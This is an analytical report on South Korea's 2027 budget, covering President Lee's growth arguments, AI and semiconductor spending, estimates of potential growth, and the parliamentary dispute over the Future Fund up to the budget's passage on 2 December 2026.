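최 and 송 (2026), in *성장 36번·지원 24번… 李대통령 "821조, 미래 위해 투자" [李대통령 시정연설]*, counted 36 uses of "growth" in Lee's speech, and 24 each of "support" and "investment". Lee warned of "K-shaped" growth, in which some people get richer while others fall behind. According to 이's transcript, Lee wanted to replace this "growth for the few" with "growth for all", and he called the choice between growth and redistribution outdated.

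He gave three principles for the budget: invest boldly without waste, prefer spending to tax breaks, and favour the regions. Under the second, the government would replace 17 tax breaks worth 1.9 trillion won, including credits for marriage and childbirth, with direct support. People who earn too little to owe income tax don't benefit from a tax credit.

On AI, Lee mostly repeated the amounts from September. He also promised to subsidize up to half the equipment costs of large companies that invest outside the Seoul area.

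Lee said that nearly all new government bonds would replace old ones, so the net increase would be close to zero. That is hard to reconcile with his government's figures, which show the national debt about 110 trillion won higher in the 2027 proposal than in the 2026 main budget. Interruptions from the floor made him pause during this part of the speech.

### The economic record

Lee said the economy had grown by 3.8 per cent in the first half of 2026 and exports of $1 trillion for the year were within reach. Exports from January to October came to $930 billion, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment* (2026). Only the United States, China and Germany have exported more than $1 trillion in a year. Lee also expected national income per person to pass $40,000, a level that only five other countries with at least 50 million people have reached.

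Higher prices explain much of the export record. South Korea exported about $711 billion of goods in 2025, so $1 trillion would be a rise of roughly 40 per cent. But the Korea Development Institute (KDI, 2026) expected exports to grow by only 10.3 per cent in 2026, excluding price changes.

The 3.8 per cent growth figure excludes price changes, so production did rise. But it measures actual growth, which a boom can push above potential for a few years, and Lee's case for the AI spending is about potential growth.

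Lee did not set out the argument step by step, but it depends on four claims:

1. Potential growth has fallen because the workforce is ageing and productivity is weak.
2. AI and chips can raise productivity and investment.
3. Companies would invest too little, or too slowly, without the state.
4. The government has chosen the right things to spend the money on.

### Is potential growth already rising?

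Lee told parliament that forecasters expected potential growth to rise two years in a row, for the first time in about 40 years. 도 (2026) reported this forecast in October in *반도체가 끌어올린 韓 잠재성장률…40년 만에 2년 연속 반등*, using data from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The last such run was in 1986 and 1987.

Other estimates differ:

| Estimate | Published | Potential growth |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Korea | December 2024 | 2.1% in 2021–23, 2.0% in 2024–26, 1.8% in 2025–29 |
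| OECD | June 2026 | 1.66% in 2026, 1.52% in 2027 |
| Calculated from IMF data | October 2026 | 1.94% in 2025, 2.14% in 2026, 2.20% in 2027 |
| Bank of Korea | December 2026 | 2.3% in 2021–25, 2.4% in 2026–28 |

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expected South Korea's potential growth rate to hit a record low in 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *OECD projects Korea's potential growth rate to hit record low in 2027* (2026). This estimate predates most of the good news about the economy. In June the OECD expected growth of 2.6 per cent in 2026, but by December the Bank of Korea was forecasting 3.9 per cent. The OECD's next estimate of potential growth may well be higher.

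Nobody can observe potential growth directly. The figures that Lee relied on come from the IMF's numbers for real GDP and the output gap, which is the difference between actual and potential output:

Potential GDP = actual GDP ÷ (1 + output gap)

If actual GDP is 101 and the output gap is 1 per cent, potential GDP is 100. Potential growth is the percentage change in potential GDP from one year to the next, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the change in the gap would move the growth rate by about 0.1 points. The second of the two rises, from 2.14 to 2.20 per cent, is only 0.06 points, so a small revision could erase it.

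In the same series, estimated potential growth fell from 2.97 per cent in 2018 to 1.28 per cent in 2020. A country's long-run capacity rarely changes that quickly, so the estimates probably reflect some of the economy's ordinary ups and downs, including the present boom.

The Bank of Korea's December estimate of potential growth gives Lee's claim some independent support, though it compares periods of several years rather than single years. The increase was the first since the bank began making such estimates from data starting in 2000, according to The Korea Times' *BOK estimates S. Korea's potential growth rate at 2.4% for 2026-2028* (2026). But it was only 0.1 points, and the bank had revised its estimate for the recent past by more than that, from 2.0 or 2.1 per cent to 2.3.

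The bank warned that the new estimate depends partly on growth that has not happened yet. Its forecast for economic growth in 2027 rose from 1.8 per cent in February 2026 (Financial News, 2026) to 4.1 per cent by December.

The bank could not tell whether the rebound would last beyond 2028, but it saw no reason to be too pessimistic. Some analysts, including Choi Ji-wook, an economist at Korea Investment & Securities, think a lasting chip boom could lift potential growth sharply, according to Herald Business. *반도체 ‘후광’ 업고 잠재성장률 반등… 40년 만에 2년 연속 상승 전망* (권, 2026) quotes critics who doubted that the whole economy had improved.

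Lee was therefore right that such a forecast existed, but he presented the most favourable one. The rebound began before any of the 2027 money was spent, so it is not evidence that the new spending works.

### Why potential growth fell

Economists divide growth into three parts with a method called growth accounting:

Output growth = productivity growth + α × capital growth + (1 − α) × labour growth

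Capital means machines, buildings, software and other things people use to produce goods and services. Labour is usually the number of hours people work. The weight α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, often about one third.

Suppose productivity grows by 1.5 per cent a year and capital by 3 per cent, while working hours fall by 0.5 per cent:

1.5 + (⅓ × 3) − (⅔ × 0.5) = about 2.2 per cent

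"Productivity" here means total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from given amounts of capital and labour. Statisticians calculate its growth as the economic growth left after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. This remainder includes the effects of better technology and management, but also measurement errors.

In 2023 South Korea's national statistics office projected that the population aged 15 to 64 would shrink by 3.3 million in ten years, from 36.7 million in 2022, or about 0.9 per cent a year. If total hours worked fell at the same rate, annual economic growth would be about 0.6 percentage points lower. The effect has been smaller so far because more women and older people have jobs.

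But ageing does not explain most of the earlier decline. In 2021 the Bank of Korea studied long-run growth per person of working age, which largely removes the effect of a changing workforce. This rate still fell from the late 1980s to the early 2010s, then settled at about 2 per cent. The bank attributed the fall to slow productivity growth and weaker investment, and recommended support for investment in AI and renewable energy, according to Kim in *Korea's Trend Growth Rate Continues to Decline to 2.0%*.

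Some of this slowdown was normal. A poor country can grow quickly by copying technology from elsewhere, and South Korea has used up much of that advantage.

In December 2024 the bank projected that potential growth would fall to roughly 1 to 1.5 per cent in the 2030s and could drop below 1 per cent in the 2040s. It estimated that better productivity could add 0.7 percentage points, according to Asia Economy's *Potential Growth Rate Expected to Plunge to Low to Mid 1% Range*. Lee's diagnosis is sound, because with fewer workers most future growth has to come from productivity and capital.

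### Can AI raise productivity?

The Bank of Korea estimated the effect of AI on the economy in two studies in 2025. One, published in February with IMF economists, used a model of the whole economy in which AI took over some tasks and helped people do others. Depending on the assumptions, AI raised total factor productivity in the model by 1.1 to 3.2 per cent and GDP by 4.2 to 12.6 per cent. GDP rose more than productivity because companies also invested more.

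These are total gains, not gains per year. If they took 20 years to arrive, AI would add about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. That could offset much of the loss from ageing, but probably not all of it. The model also assumes that companies will learn to use AI well, which is what the government is trying to achieve.

In August 2025 the bank published a survey of 5,512 workers. About 52 per cent used generative AI for their jobs, and it saved these users 3.8 per cent of their working time on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The bank calculated that this could raise productivity across the economy by 1 per cent if people used the saved time to produce more.

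People are not very good at estimating how much time a tool saves them, and some may spend the extra time resting. But AI systems have become much more capable since the survey, and many can now work on long tasks by themselves, so the 3.8 per cent is probably too low for 2026.

The survey also implies that productivity gains from AI do not require a Korean model. Half of South Korean workers were already using AI at work before Lee's first main budget took effect, and most of them used foreign chatbots.

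The chip industry raises productivity in a different way. 홍 (2026) reports in *한국 잠재성장률 2.4%⋯2000년 이후 첫 반등* that the Bank of Korea attributed its higher estimate mainly to total factor productivity. The bank suggested that information technology (IT), which is more productive than other industries, had become a larger part of the economy.

Suppose each IT worker produces 300 million won a year and everyone else produces 100 million. If IT employs 10 per cent of workers, average output per worker is 120 million won. If its share rises to 20 per cent, the average rises to 140 million, even though output per worker hasn't changed within either group.

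Such a gain is real, but it ends when the industry stops expanding and reverses if the industry shrinks. South Korea's figures may also overstate the shift. IT manufacturing rose to more than 20 per cent of GDP in 2026, more than double its share a year earlier, but that share is measured at current prices, which the memory boom has pushed up.

### Would companies invest anyway?

A subsidy for a factory that a company would have built anyway raises the company's profit but not the country's growth. Samsung and SK hynix can pay for their own memory factories, and the Bank of Korea expects investment in equipment and intellectual property to grow strongly from 2026 to 2028.

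The subsidy for up to half of large companies' equipment costs carries this risk. It could still persuade a company to build in Gwangju instead of near Seoul. That would help the region but add little to national growth, because the factory would be in South Korea either way.

The argument for public money is stronger where companies cannot keep the benefits of what they pay for. A chipmaker that trains an engineer may lose that engineer to a competitor, so it trains fewer people than the country needs. A power line serves many customers, and only the grid operator can build it. Spending a few hundred billion won is worthwhile if it prevents a lack of electricity from delaying a 400 trillion won investment by a year.

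The government also argues that the Future Fund can provide steady money for long-term investment, unlike ordinary budgets, which parliament passes one year at a time (나라경제, August). But parliament also has to approve the fund's spending every year, and the fund's income depends on the chip boom.

The timing is awkward because the Bank of Korea estimates that the economy began producing more than its potential in the second half of 2026. The bank forecasts average growth of 3.7 per cent for 2026 to 2028 and potential growth of 2.4 per cent, so the gap should widen. KDI expected core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to be 2.5 per cent in 2027, partly because of strong demand. In such conditions, public projects compete with private ones for electricians, engineers and building materials.

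The Bank of Korea was also raising interest rates to slow the economy while the government was spending more. Lawmakers asked the bank's governor, Shin Hyun-song, about this contradiction on 12 October. Shin reportedly replied that there might be no contradiction if potential growth rose in the medium to long term. That is true, but the spending raises demand at once, while a factory or a trained engineer adds to capacity only later.

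### Is the money going to the right places?

Public spending raises growth most when it removes an obstacle or helps many businesses become more productive. Providing power and water for the new chip sites removes an obstacle. Training and the trials of physical AI in construction, farming, care and logistics could help many businesses, since productivity is lower in many of these fields than in chipmaking.

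Experts quoted by Financial News (2026) in June said that potential growth would recover only if the chip boom led to more investment and higher productivity in the rest of the economy. The OECD's *Korea needs to boost regional economic convergence and tackle fiscal pressures* (2026) similarly recommended investing in education and lifelong learning, and designing policies for each region's needs. The budget funds all of these, but only a small part of it goes to AI education.

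The GPUs are harder to justify as a growth policy. Most of the money will go abroad, and the chips will be out of date within a few years. They will raise growth only if the national AI model leads to products that companies could not have built with existing models.

The infrastructure and the help for ordinary businesses fit Lee's argument that the spending will raise growth well, but the case for the national model depends more on security than on growth.

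### How much growth could 10.5 trillion won buy?

The 2027 plan is 10.5 trillion won larger than the 2026 one. The government expects GDP of about 3,150 trillion won in 2027, so the increase is small compared with the economy:

10.5 ÷ 3,150 = 0.33 per cent of GDP

To add 0.1 percentage points to growth, the spending would have to raise annual output by 0.1 per cent:

0.1% × 3,150 trillion = 3.15 trillion won

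3.15 ÷ 10.5 = 30 per cent

Every 100 won of extra spending would have to raise the country's annual output by 30 won, which is a very high return. A 10 per cent return would be respectable for a public investment, and would add about 1 trillion won to annual output, or 0.03 percentage points to growth.

Even at a 30 per cent return, one year's extra spending would raise growth only once. Output would be 0.1 per cent higher for as long as the new equipment lasted. To raise growth by 0.1 percentage points every year, the government would have to spend 10.5 trillion won above the 2026 level each year and earn the same return each time.

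The plan could do better than this in two ways. The first is by making companies invest more. At a return of 10 per cent, adding 0.1 percentage points to growth takes 31.5 trillion won of investment. If the state provides 10.5 trillion, companies would have to add 21 trillion that they would not otherwise have invested that year. This is about 13 per cent of the megaprojects' average annual cost of 156 trillion won, so it is possible if better infrastructure lets companies build much sooner.

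The other way the spending could raise growth is by spreading AI faster. The lowest estimate from the Bank of Korea's model is a gain of 4.2 per cent of GDP, which is 0.21 percentage points a year over 20 years, or 0.3 points a year over 14. Completing adoption in 14 years instead of 20 would therefore add about 0.1 points to annual growth during those 14 years, without changing the total gain.

Neither way would be enough to reach the government's target of 3 per cent potential growth. The target is 0.6 points above the Bank of Korea's 2.4 per cent, a gap of about 19 trillion won of additional output every year. At a 10 per cent return, closing it would take 189 trillion won of extra investment a year, more than the average annual cost of all three megaprojects combined.

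Some reforms could raise growth without much public spending. In December 2025 the Bank of Korea estimated that cutting household credit from 90.1 to 80.1 per cent of GDP and lending the money to productive businesses instead could raise long-run growth by 0.2 percentage points a year, according to The Korea Times. The estimate came from a simulation based on 43 countries from 1975 to 2024. A reduction that large would take years and could hurt the housing market, but the estimated gain is twice the 0.1 points that would be hard to achieve with the AI spending.

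### Who benefits from the growth?

Chipmaking produces a lot of profit with few workers. Samsung's chip division and SK hynix employ a little over 110,000 people in South Korea, about 0.4 per cent of the country's roughly 29 million workers. Even if the government's target of 100,000 chip workers meant 100,000 new jobs, they would equal only another 0.3 per cent of the workforce. Construction companies and suppliers would also hire people, but many construction jobs end when the factory opens.

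The boom has already widened the gap between IT and other industries. The Bank of Korea warned of this in February 2026 and named weakness outside IT as a risk to growth. Small companies and self-employed people depend mainly on domestic customers, so a record year for exports may do little for them.

AI could widen the gap further. In its February 2025 study, the Bank of Korea estimated that AI would probably make people in 24 per cent of jobs more productive, but that people in another 27 per cent might lose their jobs or earn less.

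Young people may already be affected. In October 2025 the bank used national pension records to show that people aged 15 to 29 had lost 211,000 jobs over the previous three years, 208,000 of them in the industries most exposed to AI. People in their fifties gained 146,000 jobs in the same industries. One possible reason is that AI can do many of the routine tasks companies used to give beginners, while experienced staff have knowledge that is harder to replace. The number of young South Koreans is also falling, and many employers now prefer experienced applicants, so AI is probably not the only cause.

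Lee acknowledged the problem in his speech and offered two answers. The first is to grow the economy. At an event in August he called young people the "truly vulnerable generation" and promised to create more opportunities for them through growth, according to Financial News' *Lee Jae-myung* (2026). This answer is weak if growth comes mostly from chips, because the chip industry can expand greatly without hiring many people.

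His other answer is to tax the boom and spend the money on people and places it does not reach. The budget included 43.3 trillion won for young people, 53.5 per cent more than in 2026 and twice the amount for AI and chips. Spending on balanced regional growth would more than double to 33 trillion won. The government would also raise the official median income, which about 60 welfare programmes use to decide who qualifies, by a record 6.7 per cent, so more people would receive help.

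This can work without creating any jobs in chip factories, and it gives poorer households a direct share of the industry's profits. But higher benefits are difficult to withdraw, and the tax revenue that pays for them depends on chip prices. Benefits also do not give young people the experience that a first job does. The budget includes internships and help with finding work, but its AI programmes could eliminate some of those first jobs.

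## September to November 2026: the dispute over spending the windfall

The PPP objected to the size of the budget and above all to the Future Fund. It did not oppose large-scale state support for companies, according to Financial News' *Massive Investment, Including a Future Fund, in a Super Budget* (2026).

Segye Ilbo found broad agreement in September that the government should put the windfall into some kind of reserve. People disagreed about whether to save while the state was still borrowing, what the fund should pay for and who should control it.

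Economists were divided too. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 October, Woo Seok-jin of Myongji University said infrastructure and training take so long that the government would miss its chance if it waited for shortages to appear. Yang Jun-mo of Yonsei University said the fund's purpose was unclear and wanted the government to cut debt instead (라, 2026, *821조 예산전쟁 개막…與野, '미래대응기금' 격돌 전망*).

### Should the government repay debt first?

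The PPP's main complaint was that debt would grow in a record year for tax revenue. Its spokesperson Choi Bo-yun pointed out that the national debt would rise by more than 100 trillion won to 1,520 trillion in 2027, while the fund held 104 trillion won with no specific use. Under the government's own plan, she added, the debt would reach 1,734 trillion won in 2030, and yearly interest would rise from 42.8 trillion won in 2027 to more than 53 trillion.

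President Lee replied on 2 November, when he met party leaders at parliament before his budget speech. He said the demand to repay debt was partly valid, but that investing was right if it laid the foundations for lasting growth, according to 송 and 최 (2026), in *李대통령, 시정연설서 '성장' 36번…"경쟁이 전쟁 되면 안 돼*.

Lee's argument supports the 45.4 trillion won that the fund would spend on programmes in 2027, but it gives no reason for the government to save another 104.4 trillion won instead of borrowing less. The savings would be held in the general reserve and the smaller reserves for the four programme areas.

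On 26 November, 52 members and current or former heads of economics and public finance associations criticised this reserve. Kim Woo-cheol, president of the Korean Association of Public Finance, said the government would be borrowing to fill a reservoir, since it planned to borrow 100.1 trillion won for the general account in the same year. He wanted the state to cut spending until it had a surplus, and to save only from that surplus.

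The economists also compared interest rates, as 여 (2026) described in *빚 내 만든 저수지 vs 미래 종잣돈…162조 미래기금의 숙제*. The government paid an average of 4.07 per cent on new bonds in October, but its example for the fund assumed a return of 3.85 per cent:

104.4 trillion × (4.07% − 3.85%) = about 0.23 trillion won a year

The same day, Ryu Deok-hyun, the president's fiscal planning adviser, replied that the money would not disappear, because the state would own it as financial assets. He asked whether an analysis that counted debts but not assets was complete.

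Ryu was right that borrowing 100 won and keeping it leaves the state no poorer, apart from the difference in interest. Using the whole reserve to borrow less would lower the 2027 debt from 48.3 per cent of GDP to 45 per cent, or about 1,415 trillion won, but would leave the government with no cash for a bad year.

The 230 billion won is also a small price for insurance, at about 0.2 per cent of the reserve. But South Korea may not need so much insurance, because a country whose debt is below half of GDP can usually borrow in a downturn. Kim Hak-soo, a senior fellow at the state think tank KDI, wrote that the government should show why a separate fund was better than borrowing less. He also wanted the law to set clear rules for paying money in, investing it and taking it out.

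### Forecasts of the debt

The windfall improved the outlook for the debt considerably. In November 2025 the National Assembly Budget Office expected the debt to grow from 1,415 trillion won in 2026 to 1,789 trillion in 2029, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deficit Debt to Surpass 1,000 Trillion Won Next Year*. Under the government's new plan, the debt would still be below 1,789 trillion won in 2030.

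The Budget Office had expected interest payments to reach 42 trillion won a year by 2029. If the PPP's figure of 42.8 trillion won counts the same payments, South Korea will reach that level two years early, probably because bond yields have risen.

In October the IMF lowered its forecasts of government debt but still expected it to rise from 46.1 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 51.3 per cent in 2031, according to The Korea Times' *IMF lowers Korea's gov't debt forecasts on improved tax revenue prospects* (2026). These ratios are 8.3 and 11.8 percentage points below its April forecasts. They are not directly comparable with the official ones because the IMF defines debt more broadly than the government does. Under the government's own plan, the managed deficit also starts growing again in 2028, as 이 (2026) noted in *‘관리재정수지’ 적자 줄었지만… 2028년부터 다시 악화*.

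Much depends on how fast the economy can grow. In January 2026 the credit rating agency Fitch cut its estimate of South Korea's potential growth from 2.1 to 1.9 per cent because the working-age population is shrinking. In November the IMF said potential growth could reach about 2.5 per cent because of investment in AI facilities equal to about 4 per cent of GDP, according to 김 (2026), in *IMF "AI 투자로 韓 잠재성장률 2.5%까지"…통화·재정 '긴축' 주문*. The IMF had not yet counted productivity gains from using AI.

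When debt is about 48 per cent of GDP, growth that is 0.6 points lower raises the debt ratio by about 0.3 points a year. The difference between Fitch's and the IMF's estimates would therefore add only about 1 point by 2030. Future deficits matter more, and ageing will make them harder to control. The OECD had already called for stronger fiscal discipline for this reason in July, according to *OECD urges stronger fiscal discipline amid aging population pressures* (Jun, 2026).

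### Temporary revenue and lasting commitments

Chip revenue can fall quickly, but benefits are hard to withdraw once people rely on them. The Budget Office expected domestic taxes to exceed their long-run trend by 167.8 trillion won in 2027, slightly more than the government's estimate of 158.5 trillion. It expected more extra revenue in 2028 but none in 2029 or 2030, as 임 (2026) reported in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*. If the Budget Office is right, the fund will have to draw on its savings after two years, even without a slump.

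By the PPP's count, 122 of the fund's 130 programmes would run for more than one year. Some of these, such as building projects, will end by themselves, but others will not. The government planned to pay up to 1.2 million won a year for each child until the age of 18 (Jun, 2026, *AI, new growth engines, youth welfare, regions to receive big boost*). For a child born in 2027, the payments would continue until 2045. The new scholarships at regional national universities would also need money every year.

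The fund would also take over old commitments. Reviewers at parliament's finance committee found that 53 of the fund's programmes had moved there unchanged from other budgets. These cost 18.2 trillion won, or 40.1 per cent of the fund's programme spending. New programmes made up 42.7 per cent, and the rest were old programmes that the government had reorganised.

Some of the programmes had little to do with new industries. The growth account included 350 billion won for electricity discounts that the state-owned power company KEPCO had been paying for. Another 526.9 billion won in the education account was for reducing the number of young children per teacher. The reviewers thought this might be worthwhile, but the cost recurs every year. If the extra revenue stops, such programmes will need money from the ordinary budget again. In December, parliament moved some of the family benefits out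 of the fund.

Choi also quoted Bank of Korea governor Shin Hyun-song's warning that lasting spending paid for with temporary revenue is hard to reverse. She said Shin had asked parliament to examine the budget strictly.

The best reply to this objection came from Corinne Deléchat, who led the IMF's mission to South Korea in November. She agreed that funds like this become risky when unstable revenue pays for permanent or mandatory spending. But she said this one would save far more than it spent, and she thought the authorities were being careful. The IMF welcomed the fund as a buffer for years when tax revenue weakens.

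### What another slump would do

National tax revenue fell during and after the most recent glut of memory chips, in 2023. It dropped from 395.9 trillion won in 2022 to 344.1 trillion in 2023 and 336.5 trillion in 2024. Corporate tax fell by 40 per cent over the same two years, from 103.6 trillion won to 62.5 trillion. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix paid no corporate tax in 2024 because they had made losses the year before. A weak property market also contributed to the fall in tax revenue.

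The government covered the gap of about 56 trillion won in 2023 without issuing extra bonds. It left some of the budget unspent, took about 20 trillion won from a fund for stabilising the currency, and cut planned funding for local governments and schools by more than 18 trillion won. Tax revenue did not pass its 2022 level until 2026.

To see what a similar slump would do to the 2027 plan, suppose that it begins in 2028. Domestic taxes start from about 530 trillion won, the fund's programmes still cost 45.4 trillion a year, and the rest of the budget relies on taxes growing along their trend of 6 per cent a year. There are two ways to repeat the experience of 2023:

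- Taxes fall by the same percentages as last time, to 13 per cent below their starting level in the first year and 15 per cent in the second.
- Samsung and SK hynix pay no corporate tax. The analyst Jae Gyun Lim expected them to pay about 125 trillion won in 2027.

| Trillions of won | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Trend of domestic taxes | 392 | 416 |
| Taxes after the same percentage fall | 461 | 451 |
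| Needed from the reserve | 0 | 11 |
| Taxes if the two chipmakers pay nothing | 405 | 405 |
| Needed from the reserve | 33 | 56 |

In the first case, taxes stay above the trend and the government can easily fund the plan. In the second, it uses 89 trillion won of its 104.4 trillion won reserve in two years. The result would be worse in practice because taxes on bonuses and share trading would also fall.

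The second case is the better guide. A slump would now cost the state more than the 2023 slump did, because the two companies pay a much larger share of all taxes. The reserve could cover a slump of about two years, but a longer one would force the government to borrow more or cut programmes.

An early slump would be more awkward, because the government planned to build the reserve from taxes it would collect during 2027. If chip prices collapsed that year, the government would have little to put into the fund.

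Forecasts are of little help in preparing for such surprises. In August 2025 the government expected tax revenue to grow by about 4.6 per cent a year until 2029, according to Asia Business Daily, which would have brought in about 409 trillion won in 2027. A year after making that forecast, the government predicted 584.4 trillion won for 2027.

### Control by parliament

Under the government's bill, ministries could change each main item of the fund's spending by up to 30 per cent without a vote. An item of 5 trillion won could grow to 6.5 trillion or shrink to 3.5 trillion, for example. For all programmes together, the limit comes to:

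30% × 45.4 trillion = about 13.6 trillion won

That is nearly two-thirds of the budget for AI and semiconductors. Choi called the fund a "second budget" outside parliament's review and a blank cheque that future generations would have to pay. The small Rebuilding Korea Party, which is not an ally of the PPP, compared the fund to an overdraft account.

The Democratic Party's floor spokesperson, Jeon Eun-su, denied that the fund would escape control. She said that parliament would examine and approve a plan listing each programme in advance, and that the government would have to report any changes to the committees without delay.

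She was right about the yearly vote, but lawmakers cannot stop a change if they only receive a report afterwards. The usual limit for a fund of this kind is 20 per cent. South Korean law allows 30 per cent for financial funds, such as those that guarantee loans, because they have to react quickly to markets. The Future Fund would build housing and pay for scholarships, which rarely need such speed. Parliament later lowered the Future Fund's limit to 20 per cent, according to The Korea Times.

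The government also wanted to give local governments more time to spend subsidies from the regional account. They could carry unspent subsidies over for two years, so they could use money from the 2027 budget until the end of 2029. Money from other funds can normally be carried over for only one year, and only with a contract or similar commitment in place. A budget official told the news agency Yonhap that design problems or objections from residents often delay construction, and that an existing account for regional development already had a similar rule. The extra time is reasonable for building projects, but it makes it harder for lawmakers to see what a given year's budget achieved.

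Lee Sang-min of the Center for Fiscal Reform argued that letting the fund receive excess revenue, the amount above the budget forecast, would reward officials for forecasting badly, according to Financial News' *Criticism of the Future Response Fund as a "slush fund"* (2026). If they forecast 500 trillion won in taxes and collected 550 trillion, much of the difference could go into a fund that is easier to control than the general account.

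Park Seong-hoon, who led the budget ministry's task force for the fund, did not deny that the fund's purpose was as broad as the general account's. He said its advantage was that it could build up savings over several years. This explains why the government wanted a fund, but it does not remove the incentive to forecast too little revenue.

### How Chile saves its copper revenue

Chile, the world's largest copper producer, deals with both problems through its Economic and Social Stabilization Fund. An independent committee estimates the long-run price of copper, and the government uses that estimate to decide how much it can spend, so officials cannot justify more spending by assuming a higher price.

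Chile set up the fund in 2007 and pays into it from budget surpluses, as Kim Woo-cheol wanted South Korea to do. If South Korea applied that rule to its managed balance, it would have nothing to save in 2027, because there would be a small deficit even with the windfall. It would have to use the extra revenue to borrow less.

The Chilean fund held about $20 billion at the end of 2008. The government withdrew about $9 billion in 2009 to support the economy after the global financial crisis, which is how such a reserve should work. Despite strict rules, the fund held only about $2.5 billion at the end of 2021, after heavy withdrawals during the COVID-19 pandemic.

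### Money for regions and schools

Local governments and schools normally receive about 40 won of every 100 won in domestic taxes. Under the 2027 proposal, all money that counted as extra tax revenue would go into the Future Fund.

Bae Jun-young, the PPP's senior member on the finance committee, explained in August how this would reduce the grant to local governments. The government would subtract the extra revenue first and apply the percentage to what was left:

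Local grant = 19.24% × (domestic taxes − extra tax revenue)

With domestic taxes of about 530 trillion won and extra revenue of 158.5 trillion, the grant would be about 71 trillion won instead of 102 trillion.

Bae said the central government had promised to help but had given no timetable. He also accused it of avoiding the existing law on budget surpluses, which requires the state to pay local governments their share and repay some debt before it uses the rest. That law covers money left over at the end of a year, not extra revenue that the government has already included in its budget.

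In 2026, by contrast, domestic taxes were on course to exceed the budget forecast by 56.2 trillion won, and local governments were due to receive their full 19.24 per cent share of the excess, or 10.8 trillion won.

The government could cite the fund's regional account in reply, but the account would make up for only about half of the loss, and its money is earmarked for particular programmes.

The new formula for schools would use 35 per cent of average economic growth over three years and 35 per cent of the average change in the number of school-age children, according to Financial News. If the government adds these two parts to the previous year's grant, growth of 6 per cent and a 3 per cent fall in the number of children would give:

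(0.35 × 6%) − (0.35 × 3%) = about 1%

The total grant would therefore rise slowly, but the amount per child would rise by about 4 per cent. Schools would give up their share of the windfall from the chip boom, and in return the government promised that the total would never fall, even in a slump.

The 2023 tax shortfall supports the government's position, because schools and local governments suddenly lost money. A fixed share of a very unstable tax is a poor basis for paying teachers. But local governments could also save part of a boom themselves, and many already have stabilisation funds for this. The case for a steadier grant is therefore stronger than the case for letting the central government decide how to use the whole windfall.

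### Inflation, interest rates and bonds

The Bank of Korea raised its interest rate in July and again in August 2026, to 3 per cent, and left it there in October. The IMF called both increases appropriate. It expected consumer prices to rise by 2.7 per cent in 2026 and 2.3 per cent in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises Korea's 2026 growth forecast to 3.9% on chip boom* (2026). The Bank of Korea's inflation target is 2 per cent.

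Extra public spending during a boom adds to demand, so the bank may have to keep interest rates higher for longer, although Shin had suggested in October that higher potential growth could resolve the conflict.

The budget did not impress bond investors. The yield on 10-year government bonds rose by 0.065 percentage points to 4.378 per cent after the government published its proposal on 1 September, according to The Straits Times. The government planned to reduce its net sales of new bonds by 13.1 trillion won, to 96.3 trillion, but Kong Dong-rak, an analyst at Daishin Securities, said a larger reduction would have been better for the market. He attributed part of the small rise in yields to a worldwide fall in the price of long-term bonds.

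The reserve of 104.4 trillion won was larger than the net amount of new bonds the government planned to sell in 2027. If the government had used the reserve to borrow less, it could have stopped adding to the supply of bonds for a year, which would probably have lowered yields.

The IMF's advice on fiscal policy became stricter during the autumn. In October its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, approved of South Korea's combination of moderately tight monetary policy and neutral fiscal policy, according to *IMF 총재, 韓 통화·재정 조합 긍정 평가...'미래대응기금' 적립 주목* (오, 2026). In November, after raising its 2026 growth forecast from 3.3 to 3.9 per cent, the IMF recommended a "somewhat more contractionary" budget. Deléchat warned that if the central bank had to fight inflation alone, high interest rates would hurt poorer households.

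She said the 2027 budget was less expansionary than its 12.8 per cent increase suggested, because tax revenue would grow even faster. The IMF judges budgets by the structural primary balance, which excludes interest payments and the temporary effects of the economic cycle, so its assessment depends on how much of the chip windfall it considers temporary.

The managed balance can be used for a rough comparison. If the windfall is lasting, the deficit shrinks from 3.9 per cent of GDP in the 2026 budget to 0.1 per cent in 2027, and the budget looks very tight. If all 162.3 trillion won is temporary, the deficit without it would be about 165 trillion won:

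165 ÷ 3,150 = about 5.2% of GDP

On that basis the deficit grows by about 1.3 per cent of GDP, and the PPP is right to call the budget expansionary.

The second calculation is probably the better guide to inflation. Unlike most tax increases, taxing the chipmakers does little to reduce demand in South Korea, because they earn most of their profits from exports and would have saved much of the money. Most of the new public spending goes to people and businesses inside the country, although some, such as the money for Nvidia's GPUs, goes abroad and adds little to Korean prices.

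## 2 December 2026: what parliament passed

The two big parties settled their dispute over the Future Fund on the morning of 2 December 2026, the day of the legal deadline. Han Byung-do of the Democratic Party and Jeong Jeom-sig, the PPP's new floor leader, signed the agreement, according to The Korea Times' *Rival parties reach agreement on $623.8 bil. budget for 2027* (2026). The parties planned a vote for 6 p.m., but it took place late that night.

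Of the 251 members who took part, 181 voted for the budget, 34 voted against and 36 abstained (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). Small parties and independents hold only about 30 seats, so at least about 40 of the 70 members who voted against or abstained must have belonged to the two parties that made the deal. Most of them were probably from the PPP.

The budget comes to 825 trillion won, 13.3 per cent more than the 2026 main budget. Lawmakers cut 6.2 trillion won from the government's proposal and added 10.3 trillion. For the first time in five years, parliament passed a larger total than the government had proposed.

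### The terms of the deal

라 (2026), in *與野, 2년 연속 예산안 법정시한 내 '극적 합의'*, and 박 (2026), in *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충*, reported the main changes. Amounts are in trillions of won:

| | Proposal | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Total expenditure | 820.9 | 825.0 |
| Size of the Future Fund | 162.3 | 201.5 |
| Future Fund spending on programmes | 45.4 | 39.0 |
| Future Fund reserves | 104.4 | 129.2 |
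| How far the government can change the fund's main spending items without a vote | 30% | 20% |
| Reduction in new government bonds | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Additional support for local governments | – | 15.8 |
| Legal basis for redeeming bonds with the fund's surplus | No | Yes |
| National debt in 2027 | 1,519.8 | 1,509.5 |

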